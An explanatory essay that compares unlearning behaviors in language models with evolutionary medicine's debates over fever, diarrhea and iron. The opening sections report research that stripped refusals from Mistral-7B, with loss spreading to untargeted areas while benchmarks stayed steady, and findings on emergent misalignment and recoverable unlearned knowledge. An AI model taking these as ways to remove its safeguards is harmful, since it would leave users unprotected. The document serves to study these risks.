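# Hidden functions and collateral damage when behaviors are unlearned from trained models

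## What it means to remove a behavior from a trained model

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model to remove specific knowledge or a specific behavior without retraining it from scratch. Developers use it to remove private or copyrighted text, knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, and unwanted behaviors the model picked up in training. Unlearning sometimes removes more than they intended.

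*From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) describes training Mistral-7B, an open language model that refuses many harmful requests, to stop refusing a set of prompts labeled "safety". The model's refusal score on those prompts fell from 94 to about 37 out of 100. Its refusal score also fell in areas the training had not targeted, from 67 to 10 on cybersecurity prompts and from 96.5 to 39.5 on prompts about religious bias. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, went from 59.1 to 58.0.

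Some of that steadiness came from the design, because the researchers kept only versions of the model whose score on a sample of the exam had dropped by less than 3%. So the experiment shows that a model can lose most of its refusals in areas nobody targeted and still pass a standard check, but not how often that happens.

### What training leaves behind

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random. During pretraining, a program feeds the network an enormous quantity of text, compares its guess at each next word with the actual next word, and uses a method called gradient descent to adjust the weights so that the guess would have been slightly better. Nobody writes a rule for French grammar or the boiling point of water. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and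 colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, points out that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

Fine-tuning continues the same process with a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. It turns a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, keeps a certain tone and declines some requests (called refusal). Fine-tuning builds these new behaviors largely from what the network already learned in pretraining.

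Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out the last digit, and the two combine. When researchers asked the same model for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same features (patterns of activity that correspond to concepts) for smallness and oppositeness became active each time. One skill may therefore run along several paths, and one feature may serve many skills, both of which make it harder to remove a single behavior.

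Even individual neurons, the network's basic computing elements, often respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) offered an early explanation. It trained very small networks on artificial data and found that they could represent more features than they had dimensions, which is called superposition. This works when few features are active at once, though the features interfere with one another. Whether large language models do the same is less certain than often claimed. The survey by Barez and colleagues still calls superposition a hypothesis and notes that neurons can come to serve several concepts for other reasons. For a developer who wants to remove something, the cause perhaps matters less than the overlap, which makes the effects of an intervention hard to predict, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026)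 observes.

A network can also hold the same information in many components, so a component with a strong effect on some behavior may be only a small part of what produces it. Researchers have found layers where they can edit a particular fact, and a single direction in a model's internal activity that they can adjust to make the model refuse more or less. But according to the same survey, finding such a direction does not show that refusal resides only there.

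### Four ways to intervene

Developers can intervene earliest by filtering the data before training, so that the model never sees the unwanted material. In one experiment the survey describes, researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text from which they had removed stand-ins for biological-weapons knowledge. The models did not acquire the knowledge, and it was difficult to bring out with further training. Filtering is close to the cleanest form of removal, but it requires a new training run and can have side effects. In another experiment the survey cites, deleting some personal information from the training data could make a model memorize more of the personal information that remained.

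Unlearning starts with a trained model and a forget set, the examples the model should lose. Developers usually also assemble a retain set, the examples on which its performance should stay the same. The bluntest method, gradient ascent, adjusts the weights in the opposite direction from training, so that the model gets worse at the forget set. Other methods scramble the internal activity that those examples produce. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical standard of success, which is that the unlearned model should be indistinguishable from one trained from the start without the forget set. For large models, that comparison is usually too expensive. Often it isn't even well defined, because a fact or skill may derive from training documents that nobody can identify.

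Developers choose what goes into a retain set, which is a weakness because they can only include what they think of.

Developers can also train a model toward a better behavior without trying to erase anything. This can be hard to distinguish from unlearning. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) counts as unlearning a method that pairs sensitive questions with a stock reply such as "I don't know", though this could equally be described as teaching the model to withhold answers. A model may also learn something broader than its examples show. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) studied models that learned harmful behavior from narrow training data. They found that a general version of the behavior fitted the training objective better than a narrow one and was more robust to disturbance.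 Training could produce the narrow version when a constraint was added.

Steering changes a model's behavior without changing its weights. While the model runs, the developer adds or subtracts a direction in its internal activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer) to strengthen or weaken a trait, and the effect ends when the developer stops. Anthropic demonstrated this on a rhyming couplet whose second line the model had planned to end with "rabbit". Subtracting the "rabbit" concept led the model to write a different line ending in "habit". Replacing the concept with "green" produced a sensible line that ended in "green" but no longer rhymed. Steering takes little compute, but a direction that works on one kind of prompt may fail on another or change several features at once.

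Suppression is the broader term for any intervention that makes a behavior appear less often, whether or not its internal cause is gone. Unlearning, retraining and steering can all be suppression. Xu and colleagues use "behavioral suppression" more narrowly to mean blocking an output while the influence behind it may remain recoverable, and they contrast it with real removal. The broader sense is more useful here because in many experiments nobody has established what happened to the cause.

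### Removing knowledge and removing a behavior

A model that has only learned to refuse requests for a toxin recipe still has the recipe, while a model that has lost it can't give it out however anyone asks. The two can look the same from the outside for a long time, which is why Xu and colleagues insist that refusal alone does not establish removal. Barez and colleagues add that supposedly unlearned knowledge often returns after a small amount of fine-tuning, sometimes on harmless and unrelated data.

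The reverse case, removing a behavior while keeping the related knowledge, matters just as much. A developer who wants a model that does not deceive will normally still want it to recognize deception when a user tries it. The Mistral experiment was also of this type, though it was unusual because the researchers removed refusal, which developers had added on purpose.

Knowledge and behavior may also be stored differently in the network. The same unlearning paper describes knowledge as typically localized, in the form of specific facts or patterns, and capabilities as spread more widely through the weights because they depend on many pieces of knowledge working together. This seems right as a rough generalization, and it would explain why an address is easier to delete than the ability to write malicious code. Given the duplication described above, it isn't a strict rule. Tendencies such as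 refusing or flattering also don't fit clearly into either category.

### Three kinds of loss

Collateral damage is the loss of a capability or safety property that the intervention was not meant to affect. The term covers several things, and treating them as one causes much confusion.

Some of the collateral damage comes from using a crude method. Gradient ascent across all of a model's weights disrupts unrelated knowledge along with its target, and in bad cases the model collapses altogether. We can infer from this damage that the method was poor, but almost nothing about the trait it was meant to remove.

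Some of the collateral damage from unlearning affects related material. If a model unlearns the chemistry of nerve agents and then does worse on questions about pesticides, the most likely reason is that the two subjects share structure inside the network, which researchers call entanglement. The pesticide answers can suffer this way even though they never depended on the nerve-agent knowledge.

Sometimes the removed trait served a useful purpose. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has a circuit, on by default, that leads it to reply that it doesn't have enough information to answer. When a question concerns a well-known person, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a feature for familiar names switches the circuit off and the model answers. When the researchers overrode this default for an unknown name, Michael Batkin, the model quite consistently said that Batkin plays chess.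 Someone who knew the default only as an irritating tendency to say "I can't answer that" might well want to remove it, but doing so would produce a model that makes things up.

A hidden function is a useful effect of a trait that people did not know about, or did not consider, when they judged the trait undesirable. Strictly speaking, a loss reveals a hidden function only when what was lost depended on the trait. Suppose a developer could remove exactly the chosen trait and disturb nothing else. General degradation and damage to neighboring material would disappear, but the model would still invent the chess player, because nothing would be left to stop it from answering.

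No such instrument exists, so it is often hard to tell which kind of loss an experiment has found. In the Mistral result, for example, refusals about cybersecurity may have relied on the refusals that the researchers removed, or the two may only share internal structure. When Mushtaq and colleagues repeated the unlearning with examples of refusal from other areas in the retain set, the cybersecurity score returned to its original level while refusals in the targeted area stayed low. This suggests shared structure, though the extra training may instead have taught the model a new way to produce the same behavior.

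Security knowledge is a plausible candidate for a strict hidden function. Barez and colleagues suggest that a model that has lost a detailed understanding of software vulnerabilities might fail to notice and avoid similar ones in new settings, creating a "blind spot" in its own safety mechanisms. They report no experiment testing this, but the example has the right form because the dangerous knowledge and the protective skill are partly the same knowledge.

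### The question, and why medicine bears on it

When developers remove a behavior from a trained model, how often do they also lose something valuable that depended on it, and can they find out beforehand?

Medicine has faced similar decisions for much longer. Doctors encounter bodily responses that look like faults and organs with no apparent use, and must decide whether to treat them, remove them or leave them alone. There is no design plan for the body, so doctors have had to infer what each part is for, often from what happened to patients afterwards. Evolutionary medicine, which studies how natural selection left bodies open to disease, has developed ways to investigate whether an unpleasant response is a defense or a defect. Some medical interventions did harm, but a great many did none. The harmless ones are easy to forget, and a comparison that left them out would make every unwanted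 behavior in a model seem worth keeping.

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that one can't understand why a model works without understanding its origins, much as biologists need an organism's evolutionary history. This comparison doesn't particularly favor caution about removing behaviors, because structures that look important in a model may be vestigial, left over from an earlier stage of training and no longer in use. In an earlier essay for The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, Saphra grants that gradient descent is not literally evolution but argues that the historical method still applies, because without a trait's history it is hard to tell a useful analysis from a pleasing story.

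Removing a trait from a model differs from treating a patient, and at least one difference favors developers. A developer can copy the model, remove the trait from the copy, and run any tests they think of on both versions, whereas a doctor can't copy a patient.

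## How evolutionary medicine tells a defense from a defect

Doctors can't try a treatment on a copy of the patient, so they need another way to judge whether a symptom is worth keeping. *Evolutionary biology and the treatment of signs and symptoms of infectious disease* (1980), by the ornithologist Paul Ewald, proposes one. It divides the symptoms of infection into three groups: adaptations of the patient's body that counteract the disease, adaptations of the pathogen that manipulate the patient, and side effects that help neither.

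The right treatment depends on the group. Suppose a cold gives someone a runny nose. If the mucus flushes out the virus, a drug that dries it up may make the cold last longer. If the virus triggers the flow and spreads through it, the same drug protects people nearby without harming the patient. If the flow is merely a result of irritated tissue, the choice depends only on whether the patient wants relief. Ewald conceded that nobody knew the function of most symptoms, but thought that existing data and fairly simple experiments could settle many cases. Twenty-five years later, Randolph Nesse's *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005) still listed whether nasal sprays prolong colds as unknown.

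According to Gadagkar (2022) in *More Fun Than Fun*, Ewald's paper drew the biologist George Williams into medicine. Williams had earlier proposed an evolutionary explanation of ageing, and Nesse, a psychiatrist, contacted him to ask whether anxiety disorders or schizophrenia might have one too. The two then wrote *The dawn of Darwinian medicine* (1991), which extended the evolutionary approach from infections to other disorders.

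### Harm that comes with a benefit

Natural selection favors traits that leave more descendants, even if those traits aren't healthy or comfortable. It also can't restart a design from scratch. Nesse and Dawkins (2010), in *Evolution*, give the human eye as an example. Its nerves and blood vessels lie between the light and the retina, and they leave a blind spot where they exit. The blind spot is a defect and has no purpose to look for.

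Other traits that look harmful persist because of a trade-off. Thicker wrist bones would break less often, but the wrist would rotate less freely. *Core principles of evolutionary medicine* (Grunspan, Nesse and colleagues, 2017) points out that less stomach acid would mean fewer ulcers but more infections. Bilirubin, the pigment behind jaundice, is an effective antioxidant, though some medical teaching treats it as a waste product. Its antioxidant effect would explain why the body makes it from another molecule that dissolves better in water and would be easier to excrete.

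A single gene can also have several effects, which biologists call pleiotropy. Selection acts on their combined result, and effects early in life count for more because a gene that kills in old age does so after most carriers have passed it on. A gene that helps the young can therefore spread even if it contributes to ageing. The sickle cell variant of the hemoglobin gene is the textbook case of pleiotropy because one copy gives some protection against malaria, while two copies cause sickle cell disease.

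Pleiotropy differs from defense in a way that matters for treatment. A cough is unpleasant, but it protects the body directly by clearing the lungs. The pain of sickle cell disease only shares a cause, a gene variant, with protection against malaria, so a doctor can relieve the pain without reducing the protection. Eliminating the variant would remove that protection, which matters only where there is malaria. Whether a treatment removes something useful can therefore depend on how far back in the chain of causes it acts. Entanglement raises a similar problem in neural networks.

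Mutation and chance often explain a harmful gene better than a hidden benefit does. Nesse (2011), in *Ten questions for evolutionary studies of disease vulnerability*, considers the sickle cell explanation solid but a poor model for the rest of medicine. The sickle cell variant is a recent change to a single letter of DNA, and almost all the other well-documented cases in which selection preserves a harmful variant this way are also due to malaria.

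### The smoke detector principle

A defense can look like a malfunction most of the time. Nesse and Williams explained this with signal detection theory, the mathematics of deciding under uncertainty.

Suppose a response does harm *c* each time the body produces it, and a danger does harm *h* if the body doesn't respond. Suppose also that the response protects completely. (If it protects only partly, *h* is the harm it prevents.) The harm in each case is then as follows.

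| | Danger present | No danger |
|---|---|---|
| Response | *c* | *c* |
| No response | *h* | 0 |

Given the cue the body has detected, the danger is present with probability *p*. Responding causes a loss of *c* whether or not the danger is present. Not responding causes a loss of *h* if the danger is present and none otherwise, so the average loss is *p* × *h*. Responding therefore causes a smaller average loss whenever *c* is less than *p* × *h*, or equivalently whenever *p* is greater than *c*/*h*.

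An animal hears a noise in the bushes that might be a predator. Fleeing burns 200 calories, while an attack it fails to flee does harm equivalent to losing 20,000. Fleeing is therefore worthwhile when the risk of attack is above 200/20,000, or 1%. At exactly 1%, the animal loses an average of 20,000 calories over 100 noises whether it always flees or never does, even though 99 of the 100 flights are false alarms. At 5%, 95 of the 100 flights are still unnecessary, but the animal would lose five times as much by staying put.

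The name comes from smoke detectors. People tolerate an alarm that goes off over burnt toast because a less sensitive one might miss a fire.

The 99% figure applies only at the threshold, and animals also respond to cues well above it. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, works through a similar example and concludes that 99% of responses will be false alarms, which overstates the share. Nesse's fuller 2005 analysis, which represents harmless and dangerous cues as two overlapping bell curves, gives lower figures. When the two kinds of cue are equally common and an unmet danger does ten times as much harm as a response, about 37% of all responses are false alarms. Making the danger a thousand times as harmful as a response raises this to 50%. If only one cue in ten then signals a real danger, the share reaches 89%. Doubling the distance between the curves, so that the cues are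 easier to tell apart, lowers it to 65%.

All of these inputs are invented. Nesse looked for measurements of such cues in biological defenses and found none. The principle gives a good reason to expect many false alarms, but a doctor can't use it to work out what share of coughs are unnecessary.

Many defenses, including fever, cough and pain, also vary in strength. The best level is the point beyond which a stronger defense would do more harm than it prevents. Bodies will overshoot or undershoot that level, so where too little defense is worse than too much, selection should favor some excess. Selection can also favor erring toward too little, because a very high fever risks seizures and severe diarrhea can kill through fluid loss.

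A more serious complication is that animals make these decisions repeatedly. *The erroneous signals of detection theory* (Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues, 2017) models an animal that uses up food reserves whenever it flees and must rebuild them before it can reproduce. Standard theory predicts that more predators should make the animal quicker to flee. In this model, more predators made the best strategy bolder, because an animal that fled at every sign of danger would starve or have to take greater risks later. When the model included a background risk of death from other causes, the best strategy became more cautious as predators went from rare to fairly common, then bolder again. So *c* and *h* are not fixed, and the simple formula can't reliably predict how a threshold should shift when the world becomes more dangerous. The basic asymmetry remains, because death is still worse than a missed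 meal.

Specialists seem to regard the smoke detector principle as useful but secondary. When Grunspan and colleagues surveyed a panel of experts, 93% of respondents said it is a core principle of the field that many symptoms are useful defenses. Only 59.5% said the same of the smoke detector principle on its own.

### Why blocking a defense is usually safe

If most defensive responses are false alarms, or stronger than they need to be, a drug that blocks them will usually do no harm. Much of general medicine consists of blocking pain, fever, vomiting and anxiety, and, as Nesse and Dawkins observe, few patients die as a result. A doctor has an advantage over the body's alarm because an examination can often show that the danger is absent. Other defenses may also protect the patient when one is blocked. And because natural selection favors whatever increases reproductive success, it can preserve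 defenses that cause misery a patient may reasonably want to avoid.

Blocking a defense usually does no harm, which encourages what Nesse calls the "clinician's illusion", the habit of seeing the defense as the problem. But codeine can suppress a cough so well that the patient develops pneumonia. This is a particular danger after surgery, when coughing helps clear the lungs, so codeine's safe record with ordinary coughs is weak evidence that it is safe for a surgical patient.

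A treatment can also suit nearly everyone who receives it and still be a bad policy. Suppose the figures are still 200 for the response and 20,000 for the harm it prevents, and the danger is real for 5% of patients. Blocking the response in 100 patients saves 200 for each of them, or 20,000 in total, and leaves 95 of them better off. But the other five lose 20,000 each, or 100,000 in total. A doctor who judged by the typical patient would conclude that the treatment worked well.

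The smoke detector principle predicts that a symptom can be suppressed safely, but suppression would also be safe if the symptom had no function. Because the principle can account for almost any harmless treatment, it is poor evidence that a particular symptom is a defense. Abed and St John-Smith (2016), in *Evolutionary psychiatry*, acknowledge that nobody knows what proportion of patients with anxiety and depression have a defense that is responding appropriately. Nesse warns doctors not to withhold treatment out of loyalty to a simplified theory.

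### What a clean record can rule out

Rare harm is difficult to detect in a small trial. If the true rate of harm is *r*, the chance that *n* patients all escape it is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *r* gives approximately 3/*n*, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the rate of harm when none of the *n* patients has been harmed. This approximation, called the rule of three, applies when *n* is more than 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who see reports of operations with no complications.

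After 300 cases without harm, the true rate of harm could still be about 1%. A treatment that injured one patient in a hundred would injure none of 300 patients about one time in twenty, and none of 100 patients more than a third of the time. On the figures used above, a 1% injury rate would exactly cancel the treatment's benefit, so 300 patients without an injury can't show that the treatment does any good on balance. Lowering the upper limit to one in a thousand would take 3,000 patients without harm.

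The rule gives the amount of harm that the record can't exclude, which doesn't mean that harm is likely. It is optimistic in at least two respects. It assumes that future patients will resemble the earlier ones, which fails when a drug tested on people with colds is given to people recovering from surgery. It also assumes that someone would recognize the harm. Pneumonia occurs in untreated patients too, so detecting a few extra cases would require comparing treated and untreated groups, usually in a much larger study.

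### Evidence that a trait has a function

A good safety record can't settle whether a trait is a defense or a defect, so researchers need other evidence. The most common kind is an argument that the trait's form fits some purpose. Nesse (2022), in *How to Test an Evolutionary Hypothesis about Disease*, calls this method weak and estimates that 90% of studies rely on it. Researchers once used it to argue that menstruation clears pathogens from the reproductive tract, but physiological evidence later showed that menstruation is more likely to increase them.

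Conservation across species is more informative, since selection tends to eliminate a trait that has drawbacks but no benefit. But it can also mislead, because some traits persist only because they are inherited and hard to change. All vertebrates, for example, share the crossing of the air and food passages that makes people choke. It is better to check whether the trait is present where it would be useful and absent where it wouldn't be. To test whether the arctic hare's white coat is an adaptation, one would compare it with close relatives that live outside the Arctic. In his checklist, Nesse calls comparison among species the "gold standard".

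Regulation is another good sign of a defense. In a fever, the body raises its own temperature set point and then works to reach it, so the heat doesn't look like a mere side effect of a faster metabolism. Fever's drawbacks strengthen the argument. A temperature of 40 °C uses up nutrient reserves 20% faster, according to a passage from Nesse and Williams that Gadagkar quotes, and if it had no drawbacks the body ought to stay that hot all the time.

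A regulated defense should also have specific triggers. Foreign matter in the airways sets off coughing, and overheating sets off sweating. The match between a trait and its function can be quite detailed. Human milk contains complex sugars that helpful gut bacteria can use but harmful ones can't. The sugars look like waste because babies can't digest them, but mothers produce the most of them just after birth, when a baby's gut bacteria are getting established. Nesse considers this strong but not conclusive evidence.

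For a doctor deciding whether to suppress a trait, the strongest evidence that it is a defense is a worse outcome when researchers block it while the danger is present. Comparing species can show that selection shaped a trait for some purpose in the past, but the doctor needs to know what a patient would lose now. *Investigating human lung resilience, its evolutionary history and its relation to COPD*, on a chronic lung disease, notes that a beneficial trait may have arisen by chance or been selected for some other advantage. Losing such a trait would harm the patient just as much. Blocking a trait also helps researchers avoid mistaking a useful defense for a cause of harm, which can happen with observation alone because the sickest patients often have the strongest symptoms.

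A test of whether fever is a defense has to block only the fever. A drug that lowers fever may also affect other parts of the immune response, and any harm could come from those effects. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying cold-blooded animals, which warm themselves by moving to warmer places. Infected lizards crawl toward heat, and those that researchers prevented from doing so were more likely to die.

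A negative result is much weaker evidence. The body has overlapping defenses, so one may compensate for the loss of another. The danger may also be absent during the test. An animal that had lost the ability to shiver would look healthy in a warm room. Many mice appear normal after researchers completely disable one of their genes, and Nesse suggests that some of those genes may serve defenses that matter only in particular situations.

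## What happened when fever, diarrhea, low iron and pain were treated

Fever, diarrhea, low iron and pain may each be a defense, and researchers have compared patients who were treated for them with patients who were not. The results range from no detectable effect to destroyed joints, and the most evidence is on fever.

### How heat helps against infection

A fever starts when immune cells detect a pathogen and release signaling molecules. These cause the brain to make prostaglandin E2, which raises the temperature set point, and the body then warms itself by shivering and sending less blood to the skin. Acetaminophen, aspirin and ibuprofen lower a fever by reducing prostaglandin production. Prostaglandins also have other functions, so these drugs affect more than body temperature.

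*Fever in Sepsis Revisited* (Tilanus and Villamil, 2025) reviews how temperatures between about 38 and 41 °C affect the immune system. The bone marrow releases more neutrophils, white blood cells that arrive early at an infection, and more of them move into the infected tissue. Other cells become better at engulfing microbes and displaying fragments of them to T cells, which direct much of the later response. Heat also seems to act directly on the T cells, making them interact more readily with the cells displaying the fragments.

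Many pathogens do badly in the same temperature range. The bacterium that causes Lyme disease grows best at 37 °C, slows at 39 °C and dies at 41 °C, according to Markota, Kalamar and colleagues (2023), in *Therapeutic hyperthermia for the treatment of infection*. In rabbits with bacterial meningitis, the bacteria grew more slowly at higher body temperatures. Some antibiotics, especially penicillins, also stop bacteria at lower concentrations when the temperature is higher.

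Before antibiotics, doctors used heat as a treatment. Julius Wagner-Jauregg won the 1927 Nobel Prize in medicine for treating syphilis of the brain by infecting patients with malaria to give them fevers. Reported cure rates were 50–80%, and 10–15% of patients died of the treatment. In the 1930s another doctor put 100 patients with gonococcal infections in a heated chamber that kept them at 41 °C for about five hours at a time. Of the 64 who could bear to finish the course, 52 were cured. These figures predate randomized trials, and 41 °C is hotter than most fevers, but they suggest that heat alone can cure some infections.

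Each extra degree of body temperature raises oxygen consumption by about 10%, and a failing heart or lung may not be able to supply the extra oxygen. Wrotek, LeGrand and colleagues (2020), in *Let fever do its job*, describe fever as a gamble in which the body harms both itself and the pathogen but usually comes off better. They favor leaving most fevers alone. But if an antibiotic is already killing the bacteria, the fever might harm the patient with little benefit, and laboratory work on immune cells cannot settle whether it does.

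### Fever drugs in mild infections

In 1990 Graham and colleagues put a rhinovirus, which causes the common cold, in the noses of 60 healthy volunteers, then randomly assigned them to aspirin, acetaminophen, ibuprofen or a placebo. Fifty-six became infected. The volunteers on aspirin or acetaminophen produced fewer antibodies against the virus and had more nasal symptoms than those on placebo. They also tended to shed virus for longer, but that difference could easily have been chance. MDedge's *Do antipyretics prolong febrile illness* notes that their illness lasted no longer.

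This trial is weak evidence that fever is useful, although people often cite it for that. Colds in adults usually cause little or no fever, and the trial found no clear loss of antibodies with ibuprofen, which also lowers fever. More likely, the drugs affected immune cells directly. Wrotek and colleagues describe a possible mechanism, in which the drugs inhibit an enzyme used by the cells that make antibodies. With only about 14 infected volunteers in each group, the differences between the three drugs may also be noise.

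It is also uncertain whether fever drugs reduce the antibody response to vaccines. Several large trials found lower antibody levels in people who took the drugs around the time of their injection, but several other studies found no effect.

Chickenpox provides a slightly better test because it does cause fever. *Antipyretic Use in Noncritically Ill Patients With Fever* (Mehmood, Al-Baldawi and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which 37 children took acetaminophen and 31 took a placebo. The children on placebo itched less and their sores finished scabbing sooner. Acetaminophen was given to make the children more comfortable, but overall it didn't. The trial was small, though, the illness was mild, and the treated children healed only somewhat more slowly.

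### Fever drugs in intensive care

If fever matters to survival, it should matter most in patients with severe infections. The HEAT trial, reported in *Acetaminophen for Fever in Critically Ill Patients with Suspected Infection* (2015), randomly assigned 700 intensive-care patients with fever to receive either a gram of intravenous acetaminophen or a placebo every six hours. After 90 days, 15.9% of the acetaminophen group and 16.6% of the placebo group had died. Over the first 28 days, the median time alive and out of intensive care was 23 days with acetaminophen and 22 with placebo, a difference that could be due to chance.

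This null result is imprecise, because the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk of death ran from 0.66 to 1.39. At the placebo group's death rate of 166 per 1,000, the trial is compatible with a range from 56 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients on the drug to 65 more.

An earlier trial gave ibuprofen or a placebo to 455 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Ibuprofen lowered their temperature, heart rate and oxygen consumption, but it did not reduce mortality.

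The estimated effect of fever treatment on deaths depends on which trials are pooled. Shime, Nakada and colleagues (2025), in *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock*, combined four trials with 1,236 patients and estimated 43 more deaths per 1,000 with treatment, with an interval from 48 fewer to 174 more. They weakly recommended against treating fever in sepsis. Prescott (2026), in *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, an international guideline, drew on 13 trials with 3,333 adults and found a relative risk of death of 1.02, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.21. At HEAT's death rate, that would be about 3 more deaths per 1,000, with a range of 23 fewer to 35 more.

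The estimate based on more data deserves more weight, so the Japanese figure of 43 is probably too high. *Fever therapy in febrile adults* (2022), a separate meta-analysis, also concluded that treating fever doesn't seem to affect the risk of death. The international guideline advises against treating fever to improve survival because the treatment takes work and shows no benefit, a reason that has little to do with evolved defenses. It leaves doctors free to treat fever for comfort.

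These trials don't show that fever does nothing, because the patients largely kept their fevers. Tilanus and Villamil cite two meta-analyses in which treatment lowered temperature by about 0.4 °C on average, which is about a fifth of the fever for a patient at 39 °C. A pilot trial in British intensive-care units had the same problem. Peters, Woolfall and colleagues (2019), in *Permissive versus restrictive temperature thresholds in critically ill children with fever*, assigned 100 children to fever treatment starting at either 37.5 °C or 39.5 °C. The two groups' average peak temperatures differed by only half a degree, and their survival and length of stay were similar. The trials are therefore fairly good evidence about whether to give acetaminophen, but much weaker evidence about what a patient would lose if the fever disappeared.

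### Cooling the body directly

Chilled fluids and cooling blankets can lower body temperature much further than drugs can, and they don't interfere with prostaglandins. Two trials that used them stopped early, and both are often cited as reasons to leave fever alone.

The first trial, in 2013, gave chilled saline to patients with meningitis and stopped when an interim review found more deaths among those who received it. The second, *Induced hypothermia in patients with septic shock and respiratory failure* (2018), cooled patients to between 32 and 34 °C. It stopped after enrolling 436 of a planned 560 patients, when an interim analysis, according to Wrotek and colleagues, pointed to higher mortality in the cooled group.

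But these trials removed the fever and then cooled patients another three to five degrees below the normal temperature of about 37 °C, in the second case explicitly. A body at 33 °C has problems unrelated to losing a fever, so although the trials are good evidence against inducing hypothermia in severe infection, they are poor evidence about fever.

A French trial by Frédérique Schortgen and colleagues came closer to the right test. They studied 200 feverish patients with septic shock, all sedated and on ventilators, and cooled half of them to a normal temperature for 48 hours. According to Infection Control Today, the cooled patients needed less medication to maintain their blood pressure, and fewer of them died early on. One would expect the opposite if fever were protecting them. These patients were in shock and already receiving antibiotics, so perhaps saving oxygen helped them more than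 the loss of immune response harmed them.

Other small studies conflict with it. In one that Markota and colleagues describe, patients with septic shock kept at 38.5–39.5 °C needed less blood-pressure medication than those kept at 36.5–38 °C. In a pilot trial of septic patients without fever, those who were warmed survived more often. A second French trial, with a planned 820 patients, compares leaving fever alone with cooling to normal. Its registry entry, *Fever Control Using External Cooling in Mechanically Ventilated Patients With Septic Shock*, gives December 2026 as the completion date.

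Observational studies are much larger, but they can't separate the effects of fever and its treatment from how sick the patients already were. Among roughly 269,000 intensive-care patients with infections in Australia and New Zealand, those with lower temperatures died more often. That could mean that fever saves lives, or that people close to death can't produce one. *Long-term health effects of antipyretic drug use in the aging population* looked at three large studies in which treated patients died more often than untreated ones. It found that external cooling seemed to account for most of the excess deaths and drugs for little, but this may be because doctors cooled the sickest patients.

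### When the harm falls on someone else

Fever also affects how an infection spreads, which a trial that follows only patients cannot measure. Someone who feels better after taking a fever drug may go to work, and may shed more virus while there. The drug can also hide the illness, much as training can hide a fault in a model without removing it. Wrotek and colleagues mention a German case of COVID-19 that researchers reported as transmission from a person without symptoms, although that person had taken medicine for a fever.

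In 2014 David Earn, Paul Andrews and Benjamin Bolker estimated how much fever drugs might increase influenza cases in the United States. They combined the few available measurements of how the drugs affect viral shedding, some from ferrets, with estimates of how many people take the drugs. Their model gave about 5% more cases of seasonal influenza (interval 0.2% to 12.1%) and about 1% more in a pandemic.

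It may seem odd that the effect is smaller for a more contagious virus. The standard equation for the final size of an epidemic explains it. If each patient would infect *R* others in a population with no immunity, the share *z* of people who eventually catch the disease satisfies

*z* = 1 − e^(−*Rz*).

When *R* is 1.2, roughly the value for seasonal influenza, about 31% of people are infected, and raising *R* by just 1% increases that number by nearly 5%. When *R* is 1.8, about 73% are infected, and the same 1% increase in *R* raises that number by less than 1%. So when an epidemic can barely sustain itself, a change in transmission far too small for any patient to notice can matter across a population.

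The model relies on sparse data and counts only effects on transmission. People could also take the drug and still stay at home, which would remove part of the problem. The result is best read as an estimate of how large a harm could go undetected in every clinical trial of fever drugs.

### Diarrhea

Diarrhea can flush bacteria out of the gut, but it can also carry them to their next host. Ewald's classification, which separates the patient's defenses from the pathogen's manipulations, predicts that stopping diarrhea should be harmful only when it is a defense.

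*Shigella* bacteria invade the wall of the intestine and cause severe, often bloody diarrhea. In 1973 Herbert DuPont and Richard Hornick published a test of Lomotil, a drug that slows the movement of the gut, in people with *Shigella* infections. According to Harris and Malyango's summary in *Evolutionary explanations in medical and health profession courses* (2005), patients who took the drug were ill for longer than those who didn't. This fits the idea that the diarrhea was clearing the bacteria. But this was a single small trial, and writers on evolutionary medicine have relied on it heavily.

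Cholera bacteria make a toxin that draws water into the gut. The patient can die of dehydration within a day, while the watery stool spreads the bacteria into the water supply. Harris and Malyango suggest that in this case an antidiarrheal might work against the bacteria. But a drug that slows the gut doesn't stop the toxin from drawing water into it, so the patient can keep losing fluid from the bloodstream while passing less stool. Doctors treat cholera mainly by replacing water and salts. This protects the patient whether the diarrhea benefits the patient or the bacteria, and it doesn't require stopping the diarrhea.

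A trial twenty years later limits what can be concluded from the 1973 *Shigella* result. Murphy and colleagues gave the antibiotic ciprofloxacin to adults in Thailand who had dysentery, and also gave some of them loperamide, another drug that slows the gut. Among those with *Shigella*, the diarrhea ended sooner with loperamide, and the researchers saw no sign that it prolonged the illness. If diarrhea helps by flushing out the bacteria, it is no longer needed once an effective antibiotic gets rid of them. But the trial doesn't show that loperamide is harmless in a patient whose *Shigella* resists the antibiotic.

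### Iron

Bacteria and malaria parasites need iron to grow. The body keeps almost all of its iron bound to proteins. During an infection, the liver also releases a hormone called hepcidin, which stops iron from leaving the cells of the gut lining and the cells that recycle old red blood cells. Iron in the blood drops within hours. Fever seems to add to the effect, since heat makes fast-growing pathogens more vulnerable when they are also short of iron.

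Low iron during an infection can look like a deficiency that needs treatment, but Wrotek and colleagues note that doctors have long known that restoring iron to normal can make the infection worse. Leaving low iron untreated isn't always safe either, because many children in poor countries really do lack iron, which causes anemia and may impair their development.

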